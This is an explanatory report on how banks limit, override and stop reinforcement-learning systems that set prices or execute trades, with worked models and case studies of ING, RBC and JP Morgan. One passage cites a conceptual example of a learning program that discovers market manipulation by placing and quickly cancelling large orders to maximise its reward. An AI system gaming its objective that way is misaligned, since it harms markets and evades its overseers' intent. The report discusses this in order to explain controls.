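# Human override and kill switches for reinforcement-learning systems in trading and pricing

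## Automated pricing and trading, and the ways to stop it

A bank's dealing desk quotes prices to clients who want to exchange currencies or trade bonds. Traders once set those prices by hand. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), reports that many firms now rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions. The FMSB is an industry body that draws on its own members for evidence. Some firms also use programs that learned to set prices or place orders by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward. How a person can limit, overrule or stop such a program depends on the work it does for the desk.

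### What the desk does

The desk acts as a market maker, continuously offering to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. Suppose it offers to buy euros at $1.0999 and sell them at $1.1001. One client sells it a million euros, and a moment later another client buys a million. The desk pays out $1,099,900, takes in $1,100,100 and keeps $200. The gap between the two prices, called the spread, is what the desk earns for being available to trade.

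The second client may be slow to arrive. Until then the desk holds a million euros of inventory, the position its trades have left it with. If the market falls by 0.0010 before anyone buys, the desk sells at 1.0991 and loses $800, four times what it would have earned from the spread.

*Internalisation by electronic FX spot dealers* (Butz and Oomen, 2017) describes two ways a desk can deal with this risk. It can keep the position and wait for a client who wants the opposite trade (internalisation), or it can hedge by trading the position away in the open market (externalisation). While it waits, it can skew its quotes. For example, a desk with too many euros lowers its bid and ask prices slightly to attract buyers and deter sellers.

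In spot FX, the exchange of currencies at the current price for near-immediate delivery, dealers usually wait to offset a client's trade against other clients' trades, a practice called internalisation. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) paper *How large are FX dealers' trade internalisation ratios?* (2016) put the internalised share of spot trading at 63%, and above 90% in some major currency pairs at dealers with a large electronic business. Those dealers often held a position for no more than a few minutes. During the market turbulence of April 2025, the ratios in the major trading hubs reached 80% or more, according to the BIS's *Non-visible trading and FX liquidity conditions in April 2025* (2025).

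Mathematical models of the desk's problem produce a similar pattern. *Market making by an FX dealer* (2021) extends an earlier model in which the same researchers proved that a dealer does best not to hedge externally while its inventory is below a threshold. The threshold balances uncertainty against trading costs and the effect of the dealer's own orders on the price. *FX Market Making with Internal Liquidity* (2025) adds the option of trading internally against a waiting order. In this model, the market maker should take that trade at once when its inventory exceeds a certain level, and otherwise manage its inventory through the prices it shows to clients.

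So a desk that internalises most of its trades manages much of its risk through its quotes. A bank that lets a program set those quotes also lets it manage much of that risk.

### Three jobs for a machine

A trading program may make markets by quoting prices, execute orders or manage a portfolio, and *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (2024) sorts the research into the same three categories.

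An execution algorithm carries out a trade that someone else has decided to make. When a fund wants to sell a large block of shares, the algorithm splits the order into small ones and decides when and where to send them. *Reinforcement Learning*, a paper by Rubtsov (2022) for the Global Risk Institute, explains that selling everything at once drives the price down, while selling slowly leaves the remaining shares exposed to later price changes. A program that chooses positions has the widest discretion of the three because it decides what to own.

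The effect of stopping depends on what the program does. If a quoting program stops, clients lose a source of prices and the desk keeps whatever inventory it had. If an execution algorithm stops halfway, the client's order is only half filled. If a program that chooses positions stops, the positions it has already chosen remain.

FMSB found that the most common use of AI in trading was a small module inside a larger system, such as one that forecasts price or volume for conventional code to use. Its review also gives an illustrative example, without naming a firm, of a spot FX dealer that uses reinforcement learning to improve execution and to skew client prices. In the example, separate checks on position, size and price run before any trade goes out.

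### Learning by reward

Rubtsov explains reinforcement learning with a game from a textbook by John Hull. Two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of eight, and whoever has to take the last match pays the other a dollar. The program is given the rules but no strategy. It usually repeats the choice that has worked best so far, but occasionally tries another at random to see if it works better. Its opponent always plays at random. After 25,000 simulated games, the program has an average payoff for each choice in each situation, and the best opening is clearly to take three matches and leave five.

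In that example, the number of matches left is the observation (often called the "state" in the literature), the number to remove is the action, and the dollar won or lost is the reward. The policy π is the finished list of which action to take in each state, written a = π(s), and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. For a market maker, the observation might include its inventory, recent price moves and the flow of client trades. The action would be a spread and a skew, and the reward would be some measure of profit minus a penalty for risk. Rubtsov warns that trading is far harder than a board game because it has many more states and actions, and experts disagree about which variables should describe the state.

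A hand-written rule can do the same job. A trader might instruct the system to double the spread when volatility doubles and to lower both prices by a fixed amount for every million euros of excess inventory. Someone chose each of those numbers and can explain why. With reinforcement learning, the designer chooses the reward and leaves the method to the program, which may find methods that nobody wanted. In an example that FMSB calls conceptual, a program trained to get the best execution discovers an advantage in placing large orders and quickly cancelling them, which is a form of market manipulation.

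A model that only predicts may estimate where the euro will trade in a minute's time, but a person or another program has to decide what to do about it. Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech he gave as an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, distinguished a "prediction engine" from a trading agent, which must also take account of its own risk and its own profit and loss. As he understood it, firms at the time took the more cautious approach of using deep learning to research trading signals, then putting the signals into more traditional and predictable algorithms. Predictions are also easier to check than trading decisions, because the actual price is known a minute later, whereas nobody can observe what a trading desk would have earned from a quote it did not make.

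### Learning live, or frozen

Some programs keep learning while they trade, so each result changes how they respond next. Others run a frozen policy, which changes only when the firm retrains it offline, on recorded or simulated data, and deploys the new version. A frozen policy still adjusts its quotes as prices and inventory change, but the same observation always leads to the same action or, in some designs, to the same odds of each action.

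A frozen policy is easier to control because the firm has a fixed object to test and a definite moment at which to approve it. In its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the EU's securities markets regulator, ESMA, lists retraining machine-learning components among the changes after which firms should consider testing again. The briefing also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that no one has tested. A program that learns live recalibrates constantly. If it also explores, as the match-playing program did, it tries out uncertain prices on real clients.

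Live learning lets a system adapt as markets change, whereas a frozen policy can become outdated. But Hall warned that a neural network that adapts too aggressively to new information may overwrite what it had learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. To think through the risks, FMSB imagines in one case study two dealers in mid-cap corporate bonds whose reinforcement-learning programs learn continuously from live trading and adjust spreads and order sizes with little human input. Based on discussions with the firms that run market-facing systems, FMSB says that these systems do not operate with full autonomy today.

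### Five arrangements that people call a kill switch

When the Dutch bank ING began to price currencies with reinforcement learning, its head of electronic trading promised "a big red button we can hit", according to the Bangkok Post's *AI model 'better' at pricing currencies than humans*. Such a button is one of several arrangements called "kill switches", which differ in what triggers them and what keeps running afterwards.

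| Arrangement | What sets it off | How fast it acts | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | An order or quote that breaks a preset bound | Before the order reaches the market | The policy and every order within bounds |
| Automatic fallback | A failed check on the policy, its data or its results | At machine speed, once the check fails | Trading, under a simpler rule or by hand |
| Human override | A person's judgement | As fast as the person notices and acts | Trading, with the person's change in force |
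| Firm's kill switch | Usually a person's decision, sometimes an automatic trigger | At once after the decision | The firm's existing positions, and everyone else's trading |
| Circuit breaker | A large price move on a trading venue | At once when the price crosses the venue's threshold | Every firm's positions, and trading on other venues |

Limits apply to each order individually. A hard block rejects an order, and ESMA expects that traders cannot lift one on their own authority. A soft block warns the trader but lets them proceed. In the systems that FMSB describes, these controls sit outside the AI layer, so a policy cannot learn to bypass them, though it may well learn to trade up to the limit.

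A fallback and an override both let the desk keep trading. A fallback might be a fixed rule with a wide spread that takes over when a data feed stops. In an override, a trader might widen the spread before an election result, or take one currency pair away from the policy and price it by hand.

The firm's kill switch has a legal definition. Article 12 of RTS 6, the EU technical standard for firms engaged in algorithmic trading, requires a firm to be able to cancel immediately "any or all of its unexecuted orders" at any or all venues. The UK text uses the same words, under *Resilience of Trading Systems*. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) clarifies that this need not be one physical button or one piece of software, as long as a single decision by the firm can withdraw all orders or any subset of them. A program that is still running can send new orders moments after the old ones are cancelled,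 so "kill switch" here means a function that cancels resting orders or quotes and also blocks new ones.

Trading venues have their own kill function. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) keeps in its handbook, a venue can cancel a member's orders when the member asks and is technically unable to cancel them itself, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. The kill function affects one member at a time, while a circuit breaker halts trading for everyone on the venue, whoever caused the price move.

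In an invented example, the five controls respond very differently to the same fault. A desk's price feed for the euro freezes, the market rises by 0.0003, and the policy keeps selling euros at the old price. A limit that rejects quotes more than 0.0050 away from the market lets all these quotes through, and if it reads the same frozen feed, it would let through much larger errors. Each million euros sold costs the desk about $300. If the desk may be short by at most 20 million euros, the position limit stops the selling at a loss of about $6,000. A fallback triggered by the age of the feed would have acted much earlier. A trader who noticed the problem could have taken over that one currency pair. A kill switch set to stop everything would also have withdrawn sound quotes in other currencies and any hedging orders in progress, and would have left the desk with its short position of 20 million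 euros. The price move would have been too small to trigger any circuit breaker.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

People can oversee such a system by approving each action before it takes effect, by watching the system as it acts and stepping in when needed, or by reviewing the record afterwards. "Human in the loop" properly means approving each action, though people often use it for live supervision as well.

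Human approval of each trade is still practical where trading is slow enough. In an example from FMSB, a client asks for a price and a sales trader sees an AI tool's suggestion before the quote becomes final. The trader has time to disagree but may come to rely on the suggestion without applying judgement. ESMA holds that a trade still legally counts as algorithmic if an algorithm sets the order's price, timing or quantity, even when a trader authorises the order before it goes out.

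A person cannot approve streamed prices one by one. A hypothetical desk that updates 30 currency pairs five times a second, a modest rate, produces 150 quotes a second and 4.3 million in an eight-hour shift. If a trader took two seconds to check a quote, ten newer ones should already have replaced it by the time it was approved. Faster traders would exploit the outdated quotes, so the safeguard would lose the desk money. A person can instead approve the policy and its limits before the policy goes live.

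This leaves watching as the main form of live oversight, and FMSB reports that intervention in current systems ultimately rests with human traders. If a supervisor takes thirty seconds to notice a fault and act on it, which is quick for a human, the same desk will already have sent out 4,500 quotes, with only the limits and fallbacks to contain the damage.

Officials seem to disagree about how much human involvement to expect. The FCA speech *Composing the future* calls a human in the loop essential because a machine built to maximise profit may not recognise conduct that an analyst would know to be deceptive. Speaking for the Bank of England in *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that relying on a human in the loop "for all agent actions" was unlikely to be realistic. Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank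 and at the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, suggested that overall accountability matters more. Much of the disagreement disappears when approving each action is distinguished from supervising the system. Breeden was discussing autonomous AI agents in general, but her objection to approving every action applies just as strongly to a pricing policy. Addressing the FCA's concern about deceptive conduct requires someone who understands what the system is doing, and that person can be a supervisor or a reviewer.

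Review after the event is too late to stop the trades it examines, but it can catch what a supervisor watching a screen would miss, such as a small loss on every trade with one type of client. FMSB relies on it for models whose outputs nobody can explain, since a firm can still measure their results. If the policy is frozen, the firm can apply the findings to the next version before deploying it, but a policy that learns live may have changed again before the review is finished.

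## How a reinforcement-learning system sets prices

*High-frequency trading in a limit order book* (Avellaneda and Stoikov, 2008) presents a model of how far a market maker should skew its prices for a given inventory. Researchers who train programs to quote prices still build on this model or compare their results with it.

### The classical formula

The model has one market maker, which offers to buy a single share at one price and sell a single share at another. It can change both prices at any moment without cost. The mid-price, halfway between the market's best buying and selling prices, moves at random with no trend. Six quantities determine the quotes:

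- s is the mid-price.
- q is the inventory in shares. It is negative if the market maker has sold shares it does not own.
- σ is the volatility, the typical size of a price move over one unit of time.
- T − t is the time left until the end of the trading period, when the market maker values its inventory at the mid-price.
- γ is risk aversion. A higher γ means the market maker gives up more profit to avoid uncertainty.
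- k measures how quickly trades dry up as a quote moves away from the mid-price.

The calculation has two steps. The first gives the reservation price r, which is what a share is worth to this market maker given what it already holds:

r = s − qγσ²(T − t)

The second gives the total spread, which the market maker places evenly around r:

spread = γσ²(T − t) + (2/γ) ln(1 + γ/k)

Suppose the mid-price is 100 and the market maker holds three shares, with γ = 0.1, σ = 2, T − t = 1 and k = 1.5. The reservation price is 100 − 3 × 0.1 × 4 × 1 = 98.8. The spread is 0.4 + 1.29, or about 1.69, so the market maker bids 97.95 and offers at 99.65. With no inventory, it would bid 99.15 and offer at 100.85.

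Both prices fall because each extra share adds more risk than the one before. In the model, q shares held to the end are worth qs minus a risk charge of ½γσ²(T − t)q². With these numbers the charge is 0.2q², or 0.8 for two shares, 1.8 for three and 3.2 for four. Buying a fourth share would add 1.4 to the charge, so that share is worth only 98.6 to the market maker. Selling one of the three would remove 1.0, so the market maker would accept as little as 99.0 for it. The reservation price is halfway between these two values. In this example the market maker offers to sell a share for 0.35 less than the mid-price to reduce its holding.

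The lower quotes attract more buyers and fewer sellers. Avellaneda and Stoikov assume that trades arrive at a rate of A × e^(−kδ), where δ is the distance between the quote and the mid-price, and their simulations set A at 140. With no inventory, the market maker can expect about 39 buyers and 39 sellers per unit of time. If it holds one share, it lowers both quotes by 0.4 and can expect about 72 buyers and 22 sellers, which soon pushes its inventory back towards zero.

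The first term of the spread is compensation for risk. The second reflects a trade-off, since wider quotes earn more on each trade but attract fewer trades. When γ is small, this second term is close to 2/k.

Avellaneda and Stoikov ran 1,000 simulations comparing a market maker that skewed its quotes according to its inventory with one that had the same average spread but always centred its quotes on the mid-price. With risk aversion γ = 0.1, the skewing market maker earned slightly less on average (65.0 against 68.4), but the standard deviation of its profit was roughly half as large (6.6 against 12.7). At γ = 1, it earned 31.4 against 44.0, with a standard deviation of 5.0 against 11.0. The firm has to choose γ itself, because the right value depends on how much profit it will give up for safety.

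It also takes σ and k as inputs and treats both as constant. Most importantly, it assumes that orders arrive at random and carry no information about where the price is going. Real clients often buy just before a price rises, so the market maker sells to them too cheaply.

### The same task as trial and error

A program trained by reinforcement learning can set prices without a formula for how orders arrive. It chooses a spread and a skew based on a state made up of its inventory, recent volatility and client flow. Its reward for each step is its trading profit, including any change in the value of its inventory, minus a penalty of φq², where q is the inventory. This penalty has the same form as the classical risk penalty, but the designer sets φ directly.

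Q-learning is one of the simplest training methods. The program keeps an estimate of the total future reward for every combination of state and action, and corrects the estimate after each step. Hoque, Ferdaus and Hassan (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making*, give the standard rule, which amounts to this:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + β × best estimate in the next state − old estimate)

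The learning rate α limits how far one result can move the estimate. The discount factor β makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the program holds three shares, the mid-price is 100 and φ is 0.05. It quotes 98.75 and 100.45, a client buys at 100.45, and the mid-price does not change. The trading profit is 0.45. The program now holds two shares, so the penalty is 0.05 × 2² = 0.20 and the reward is 0.25. Its old estimate for these quotes was 0.60, its best estimate for a holding of two shares is 1.00, α is 0.1 and β is 0.9. The trade therefore implies a value of 0.25 + 0.9 × 1.00 = 1.15, which is 0.55 above the old estimate. The program raises its estimate by a tenth of that difference, to 0.655. After many such corrections, it picks the quotes with the highest estimate for each state.

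Changing φ changes which quotes have the highest expected reward. In an example with the same holding of three shares, centred quotes have a 20% chance of a sale and a 20% chance of a purchase in each step, with at most one trade per step. If these chances vary with distance as in the classical model, lowering both quotes by 0.40 raises the chance of a sale to 36% and reduces the chance of a purchase to 11%. Lowering both by 0.80 makes the chances 66% and 6%. The table gives the expected reward for one step.

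| Quotes | Expected trading profit | Expected q² after the step | Reward if φ = 0.01 | Reward if φ = 0.05 | Reward if φ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.15 / 100.85 | 0.34 | 9.40 | 0.25 | −0.13 | −1.07 |
| 98.75 / 100.45 | 0.30 | 7.95 | 0.22 | −0.10 | −0.89 |
| 98.35 / 100.05 | 0.13 | 6.10 | 0.07 | −0.17 | −0.78 |

With the smallest penalty φ, the program does best to leave its quotes centred. At φ = 0.05 it should lower them by 0.40, and at φ = 0.15 by 0.80. A program that looks further ahead would start to skew its quotes at a lower φ, because it incurs the penalty again at every step until it sells. Nobody sets the skew directly, so a trader who thinks the program carries too much inventory has to ask for retraining with a higher φ or impose an external limit.

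Designers also choose how to calculate the inventory penalty. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2026) subtracts a fixed amount per lot held, so the tenth lot adds the same penalty as the first. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Market Making as a Stochastic Control* (Zimmer and Costa, 2025) deducts part of any gain on inventory from price moves, which makes speculation less rewarding.

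In the classical formula, the skew grows with σ², so it quadruples when volatility doubles. A fixed penalty lacks this scaling. Cheridito and Weiss trained their program with and without a penalty. When the program could place up to two lots at a time, the penalty cut the standard deviation of profit by two-thirds in their simplest simulated market but by only a third in their hardest. They suggest trying a penalty that varies with market conditions.

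### From simulator to live trading

A table of estimates becomes unmanageable when the state includes dozens of prices and volumes, so recent systems use neural networks. Cheridito and Weiss use one network (the actor) to set the odds of each action and another (the critic) to predict the total reward to come. Training raises the odds of the actions the program took if a session turns out better than the critic predicted, and lowers them if it turns out worse.

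This takes a great deal of practice. Their program trained for 800 rounds of 1,280 simulated sessions, each representing ten minutes of trading, for a total of more than 19 years of trading around the clock. No desk could gather so much experience with real clients, and Hoque and colleagues point out that exploration in a real market can be prohibitively expensive because bad decisions lose money.

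A simulator can produce unlimited sessions and react to the program's orders, but its designer has to decide how the other traders behave. Recorded data come from real traders, but Zimmer and Costa note that training on such data leaves out the effect of the program's own orders on the market. A back-test, which runs the policy on past data, also requires an assumption about which of the policy's quotes clients would have accepted. It is most useful on periods not used in training, where it can at least show how the policy responds to real price moves.

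A firm can then run the policy alongside the existing desk, on live data but without sending orders. This shows whether the data arrive as expected, how long each quote takes to calculate, how often quotes would breach a limit and where they differ from the desk's. It cannot show whether clients would have traded at those prices. The policy also has no inventory from real trades of its own, so it has to use either the desk's inventory or one built from hypothetical trades.

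A firm therefore sees how clients actually respond only after release. A cautious firm would freeze the policy, start with a few products, small sizes and tight limits, and then compare the results with the simulator's.

### Results in simulations and back-tests

Recent papers report that learned policies beat simpler ones in simulators or on recorded data, without real clients. Cheridito and Weiss, at ETH Zurich, built three artificial markets. The first contains only traders who act at random. The second adds traders who react to an imbalance between buy and sell orders, and the third adds traders who follow a smoothed version of that imbalance, which creates longer price trends. Their program places orders every 30 seconds for ten minutes and must then close its position.

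Its competitors are three fixed rules. Two always quote at the same distance from the market, while the third offers to sell more and buy less when its inventory is high. The table shows the average result over 10,000 test sessions when each could place up to 20 lots at a time. Results are in ticks (the smallest price step) per lot of that 20-lot limit, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Simulated market | Learned policy | Inventory rule | Quotes at the best prices | Quotes one tick further out |
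|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random traders | 4.66 (1.41) | 4.26 (1.59) | 3.84 (2.62) | 1.48 (2.82) |
| Plus traders who react to imbalance | 5.68 (1.03) | 1.22 (1.92) | 2.88 (2.21) | 2.55 (1.82) |
| Plus traders who follow trends | 4.99 (1.07) | −1.44 (2.12) | 0.73 (2.73) | 2.05 (1.95) |

The inventory rule performs almost as well as the learned policy when the other traders act randomly, but it loses money once trends appear, probably because it rebalances just as the price moves against it. In harder markets, the learned policy places more of its orders further from the best prices, so other traders fill 44% of its order volume in the hardest market, compared with 60% in the easiest.

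The comparison favours the learned policy in some ways, because it adapted to each market during training while the inventory rule kept one setting throughout. The policy's success also depended on the probability distribution from which the program draws its actions, a technical choice that few supervisors would think to ask about. When Cheridito and Weiss replaced that distribution and kept the training settings the same, the average result in the hardest market fell from a gain of 4.99 to a loss of 6.18. This fits Hoque and colleagues' conclusion, from a review of 167 articles, that implementation quality often matters more than the algorithm's sophistication.

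In *Reinforcement Learning with Hawkes-Structured Networks for Market Making* (2026), Acero of J.P. Morgan and Plank and Zhang of Imperial College London studied orders that arrive in clusters because each order makes another more likely for a while. They built a network with a fading memory of recent orders, and they penalised the square of its inventory and capped its position at five units. They trained it 30 times, from different random starting points, in each of seven simulated settings. It earned 5% to 32% more reward than the best competing network in five settings and tied in the other two. They compared it only with other neural networks, so the study does not show whether it would beat a trader or the classical formula.

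Zimmer and Costa compared their program with a rule named after Stoikov. The program had a Sortino ratio, which divides return by the volatility of losses, of 0.75, against 0.43 for the rule. But that rule sets its quotes from volatility and the average spread, not inventory, so it lacks the skew central to the 2008 model. They also tested the program under the same market settings they had used to train it.

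### Four ways to fail

A simulator may leave out market conditions that the program will face in live trading. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Latency and Inventory Risk in Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, argue that earlier systems ignored the delay between choosing a price and the order reaching the exchange. In their example, a market maker sees apples at $2.00 and decides to buy at $1.95 and sell at $2.05, but apples cost $2.10 by the time its orders arrive. It sells at $2.05, which is now too low, nobody sells to it at $1.95, and it is left with a one-sided position. Jiang and colleagues added random delays of tens of milliseconds to their test environment and report better results than earlier methods on four sets of real market data. From the first day, a supervisor watching a policy trained without delays would see it earn less per trade than in testing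 and repeatedly build up inventory on one side, even though its quotes looked reasonable when it chose them.

The market may also enter a state absent from the training data. If volatility doubled in the earlier worked example, the classical formula would lower the reservation price from 98.8 to 95.2 and widen the spread from 1.69 to 2.89. A neural network trained only on calm markets would still produce a price, but that price might not move in the right direction. Acero and colleagues tested their network in a market that switched between two hidden states, but they had trained it on the same switches. The warning sign on a supervisor's screen would be a volatility reading far outside the training range beside a spread that had barely changed, and losses on inventory would follow quickly.

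If the reward leaves out a risk or an expense, nothing trains the program to avoid it. Cheridito and Weiss tested a reward with no penalty for inventory risk. With up to two lots in the simplest market, the program's average profit rose from 6.03 to 7.95, but its profits varied almost three times as much. This failure is hard to spot because the main profit figure looks better than expected, so the supervisor would have to notice the larger positions and more erratic daily results. If the reward omitted hedging fees instead, the screen might show a healthy trading profit while the fees mounted up in a separate account.

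Competitors can adapt even if the policy is frozen. Fernández Vicente (2025), in *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that JPMorgan partly funded, warns that market changes can make a sound strategy stop working without notice. He trained market makers against zero, one, five and seven competitors, and developed a method that shifts weight between several trained policies as conditions change. That may help when one of the policies suits the new conditions, but a rival may do something that none of them encountered in training. For example, a rival might learn when the desk's prices lag behind the market and trade with the desk only at those times.

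The supervisor might see normal spreads and steady volumes for weeks while the trades slowly got worse. The markout is a useful measure because it compares a trade's price with the mid-price a short time later. In Cheridito and Weiss's simulations, orders of up to 20 lots at the best prices had an average 30-second markout of 0.45 ticks against random traders and −0.06 in the hardest market. A chart of markouts by client would show a similar decline spread over several weeks, but the supervisor could easily miss it on a screen that showed only the day's profit and inventory.

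## Which banks, brokers and exchanges use these systems

Firms keep their trading desks' markout charts private, so outsiders learn about live reinforcement-learning systems from interviews, press releases, suppliers' web pages and a few surveys. *The Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Finance* (2024) covers 167 publications on the technique, but only a handful of firms have said publicly that they use it with real clients. Among exchanges, Nasdaq's Dynamic M-ELO order type relies on reinforcement learning, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved it, according to the trading website LiquidityFinder.

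The table lists five bank systems that the banks, a supplier or journalists have linked to reinforcement learning.

| System | What the program decides | Reinforcement learning? | Who describes it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ING's currency-pricing model | The spreads that clients see | Yes, according to ING | ING's head of electronic trading | In use in 2025 |
| RBC's Aiden | When to trade, and how much, while filling a client's order | Yes, according to RBC | RBC and its research lab | Live in shares since 2020 |
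| JP Morgan's LOXM | How to place limit orders while filling a client's order | Yes, according to JP Morgan | JP Morgan staff | Reported worldwide launch at the end of 2017, unclear since |
| JP Morgan's DNA | Order placement and execution style in currencies | Unclear | JP Morgan, through the trade press | Withdrawn |
| Nomura's government-bond system | Prices in reply to clients' requests | Yes, according to the supplier | The supplier | Unclear |

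### ING's currency prices

The fullest account of any of these systems is a 2024 Bloomberg interview carried by the Bangkok Post. Simon Bevan, ING's global head of electronic trading, said that a reinforcement-learning model had taken over watching the market, adjusting spreads and managing the risk, which the bank's London traders used to do by hand. He described that work as a full-time job for one person.

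Five months earlier, ING had hired James Robinson, who has a doctorate in machine learning, from the electronic currency trading team at UBS. The model took three months to build and another six weeks to test. Kimiya Minoukadeh, ING's newly appointed head of quantitative trading, said traditional algorithms struggled to measure and react to fast changes in the currency market.

Bevan said the model had "definitely outperformed a human". He gave no figure, and it is unclear from the article whether he meant profit, risk or the number of trades won, or whether the model and the traders priced the same currencies over the same period.

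Six weeks, or about 30 trading days, is a short time to establish such a claim. Suppose ING compared the model's profit with a trader's each day, and the difference had a standard deviation of $20,000. The average difference over 30 days would have a standard error of about $3,650 ($20,000 divided by the square root of 30). The model would need to be ahead by roughly $7,300 a day, twice the standard error, before luck became an unlikely explanation. ING could get a more precise answer by comparing the markouts of thousands of individual trades. But if those six weeks were calm, even this data would not show how the model behaves in a crisis.

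The trading team still has a duty to monitor the model and stop it if it malfunctions. Bevan mentioned the "big red button" in this context but did not explain what it does. It might withdraw all of ING's currency quotes, which would leave clients without prices, or it might only switch off the model and return control of the spreads to a trader or an older algorithm. The article also does not say who may press the button or whether anyone has.

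Bevan said the model passed ING's strict approval process surprisingly smoothly. He called the process "very deterministic" and said people were comfortable with it as long as the bank could explain and document it. If he meant that the same market conditions always produce the same price, that would fit a frozen policy. But he did not say whether the model keeps learning while it trades.

A later description suggests the model has a narrower role than the interview described. Euromoney's *CEE's best FX bank 2025*, an article about ING's award, refers to a "reinforcement model to adaptively change the spreads", which Bevan told the magazine had a huge impact on the bank's pricing. If the model sets only the spread, other software must choose the mid-price, the skew and the hedges. ING could then replace the model with a fixed wide spread and keep quoting, which would be much harder if the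 model ran the whole desk.

According to Central Banking's *How FX pricing is adapting to Trumpian markets*, ING has an algorithm that looks for signs of an abrupt market shift and adjusts the bank's prices. On 16 July 2025, reports spread that President Trump planned to fire Jerome Powell, the chair of the US Federal Reserve. "On the Powell news, it really kicked in," Bevan said. The algorithm may be separate from the reinforcement-learning model, because its job is to detect shocks. If so, ING has an automatic safeguard that can act well before anyone intervenes. Bevan's remark confirms that the algorithm reacted, but not that it chose good prices or that traders did not intervene.

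Behavox (2025), a software supplier to ING, mentioned the bank's "ongoing use of AI in currency pricing models" in a November 2025 press release. Bevan had told Bloomberg that he wanted to extend the approach to other asset classes. ING has since hired a specialist in electronic interest-rate trading, and FF News reported that its electronic trading team would keep growing in 2026. This hiring does not establish that ING now uses a learned policy to price bonds.

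In May 2026, Bevan described a different use of AI. He told Szalay (2026), in *Vibe Coding Lands in FX as ING Dials-up AI Use*, that ING's quantitative trading desk was using AI to write code almost every day, with senior staff checking the output. In one of the first uses, the AI wrote both a piece of code and the framework for testing it. This saves time, but if the AI misunderstands the task, it could make the same mistake in the code and in the test that should catch it.

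Bevan also said that rules needed updating, because frameworks existed for AI that deals with clients but not yet for AI in trading. FMSB, by contrast, argues that existing requirements for models and trading algorithms already apply to AI, and sees no clear need for a separate framework at present. The two positions are partly compatible, since Bevan was discussing AI that writes code and FMSB was discussing models that influence prices and trades.

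### RBC's execution algorithms

RBC's Aiden executes clients' orders and does not make markets. RBC Capital Markets launched it in October 2020 and said it had developed the platform with Borealis AI, the bank's research centre (RBC Capital Markets, 2020).

Aiden's first algorithm is designed to match or beat the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), a standard benchmark for share trades. VWAP is the average price of all trades in a period, weighted by the number of shares in each trade.

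In a lecture at the University of Alberta, Taylor gives a simple description of the learning problem. The program observes information about the share and the market, then does nothing, trades a little or trades a lot. Its reward depends on how its price compares with VWAP. In practice, Aiden feeds more than 200 inputs into a neural network, according to Verdict, which contrasts it with older VWAP algorithms that follow static rules. So Aiden mainly replaced fixed rules, whereas ING's model replaced a trader's manual work.

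In 2022 RBC added a second algorithm, Aiden Arrival, according to RBC Borealis' *About Aiden*. Its benchmark is the market price when the client's order arrives. The choice of benchmark can determine whether a trade is judged good or bad. Suppose a client orders shares at $50.00, the price rises during the day and the VWAP is $50.20. If the algorithm pays an average of $50.15, it beats VWAP by 5 cents a share but pays 15 cents more than the arrival price. Rewarding a program for beating VWAP does little to discourage this result, whereas rewarding it against the arrival price should train it to buy earlier when it predicts a price rise.

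Public descriptions of RBC's Aiden, including one by an RBC executive, leave unclear whether it keeps learning while it trades, which is its most important feature for control. Verdict says that Aiden learns from each action and continuously improves its execution. Hilton, the RBC executive, writes of "deep real-time reinforcement learning" in *RBC's Aiden VWAP*, an article in the trade magazine The Trade that presented the algorithm as available to clients in the UK and Europe. These phrases could describe live learning, or a frozen policy that responds to new prices in real time. A firm would have to ask RBC which is true to know whether last month's tests still apply.

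RBC took much longer than ING to reach live trading. WatersTechnology's *Inside RBC's Aiden project* (2021) describes five years spent working out what good execution should look like, followed by five years of experiments with deep learning. The comparison with ING's three months is loose because RBC's figure includes early research, while ING's covers only the building of one model. A model built quickly can still be hard to control. ING's model deals directly with clients, and a bad spread can attract the wrong trades within seconds.

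RBC has also planned to extend the technique to currencies and interest-rate products, a managing director said in *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos*. In its launch release, RBC promised clients better results in a "measurable and explainable way". Clients can test part of that promise by comparing Aiden with another broker's algorithm on similar orders, because they know when they sent each order and what price they got. ING's clients see only the final price, so they cannot tell how much the model contributed to it.

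### JP Morgan's launch and its withdrawal

JP Morgan announced a similar system three years before RBC. Markets Media's *J.P. Morgan to Take AI Trading Global* (2017), relaying a Financial Times report, describes LOXM as a deep reinforcement-learning program that executed clients' share orders. It had learned from billions of past and simulated trades. After a successful test in Europe, the bank planned to introduce it worldwide.

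JP Morgan used reinforcement learning to train LOXM to place limit orders, which trade only at a stated price or better, the bank's Vaslav Glukhov said in a conference talk reported by FIA, the futures industry's trade association. When selling, LOXM had to set a price low enough to avoid waiting too long for a trade, but not so low that the client lost money unnecessarily. It did not choose which shares the client should own, so the description "AI trading platform" makes it sound broader than it was.

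David Fellah, who led a quantitative research group at the bank, told the Financial Times that humans had previously tailored execution to each client. Pulse Nigeria repeats a stronger claim by JP Morgan that LOXM saved significant sums in trials and far outperformed existing manual and automated methods. This claim compares LOXM with both people and older algorithms, whereas Bevan made only one comparison. Assessing it would still require the size of the saving and the mix of orders. If LOXM received easier orders than the human traders, its results would look better even if it were no more skilled.

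Fellah said that JP Morgan restricted what LOXM could do while it learned and kept it within the same risk framework as the bank's other electronic trading. This implies that the bank relied on limits outside the learned policy, although he did not say what they were. Glukhov told Informa Connect, a conference organiser, that the project had to deliver the best execution for clients and satisfy regulators.

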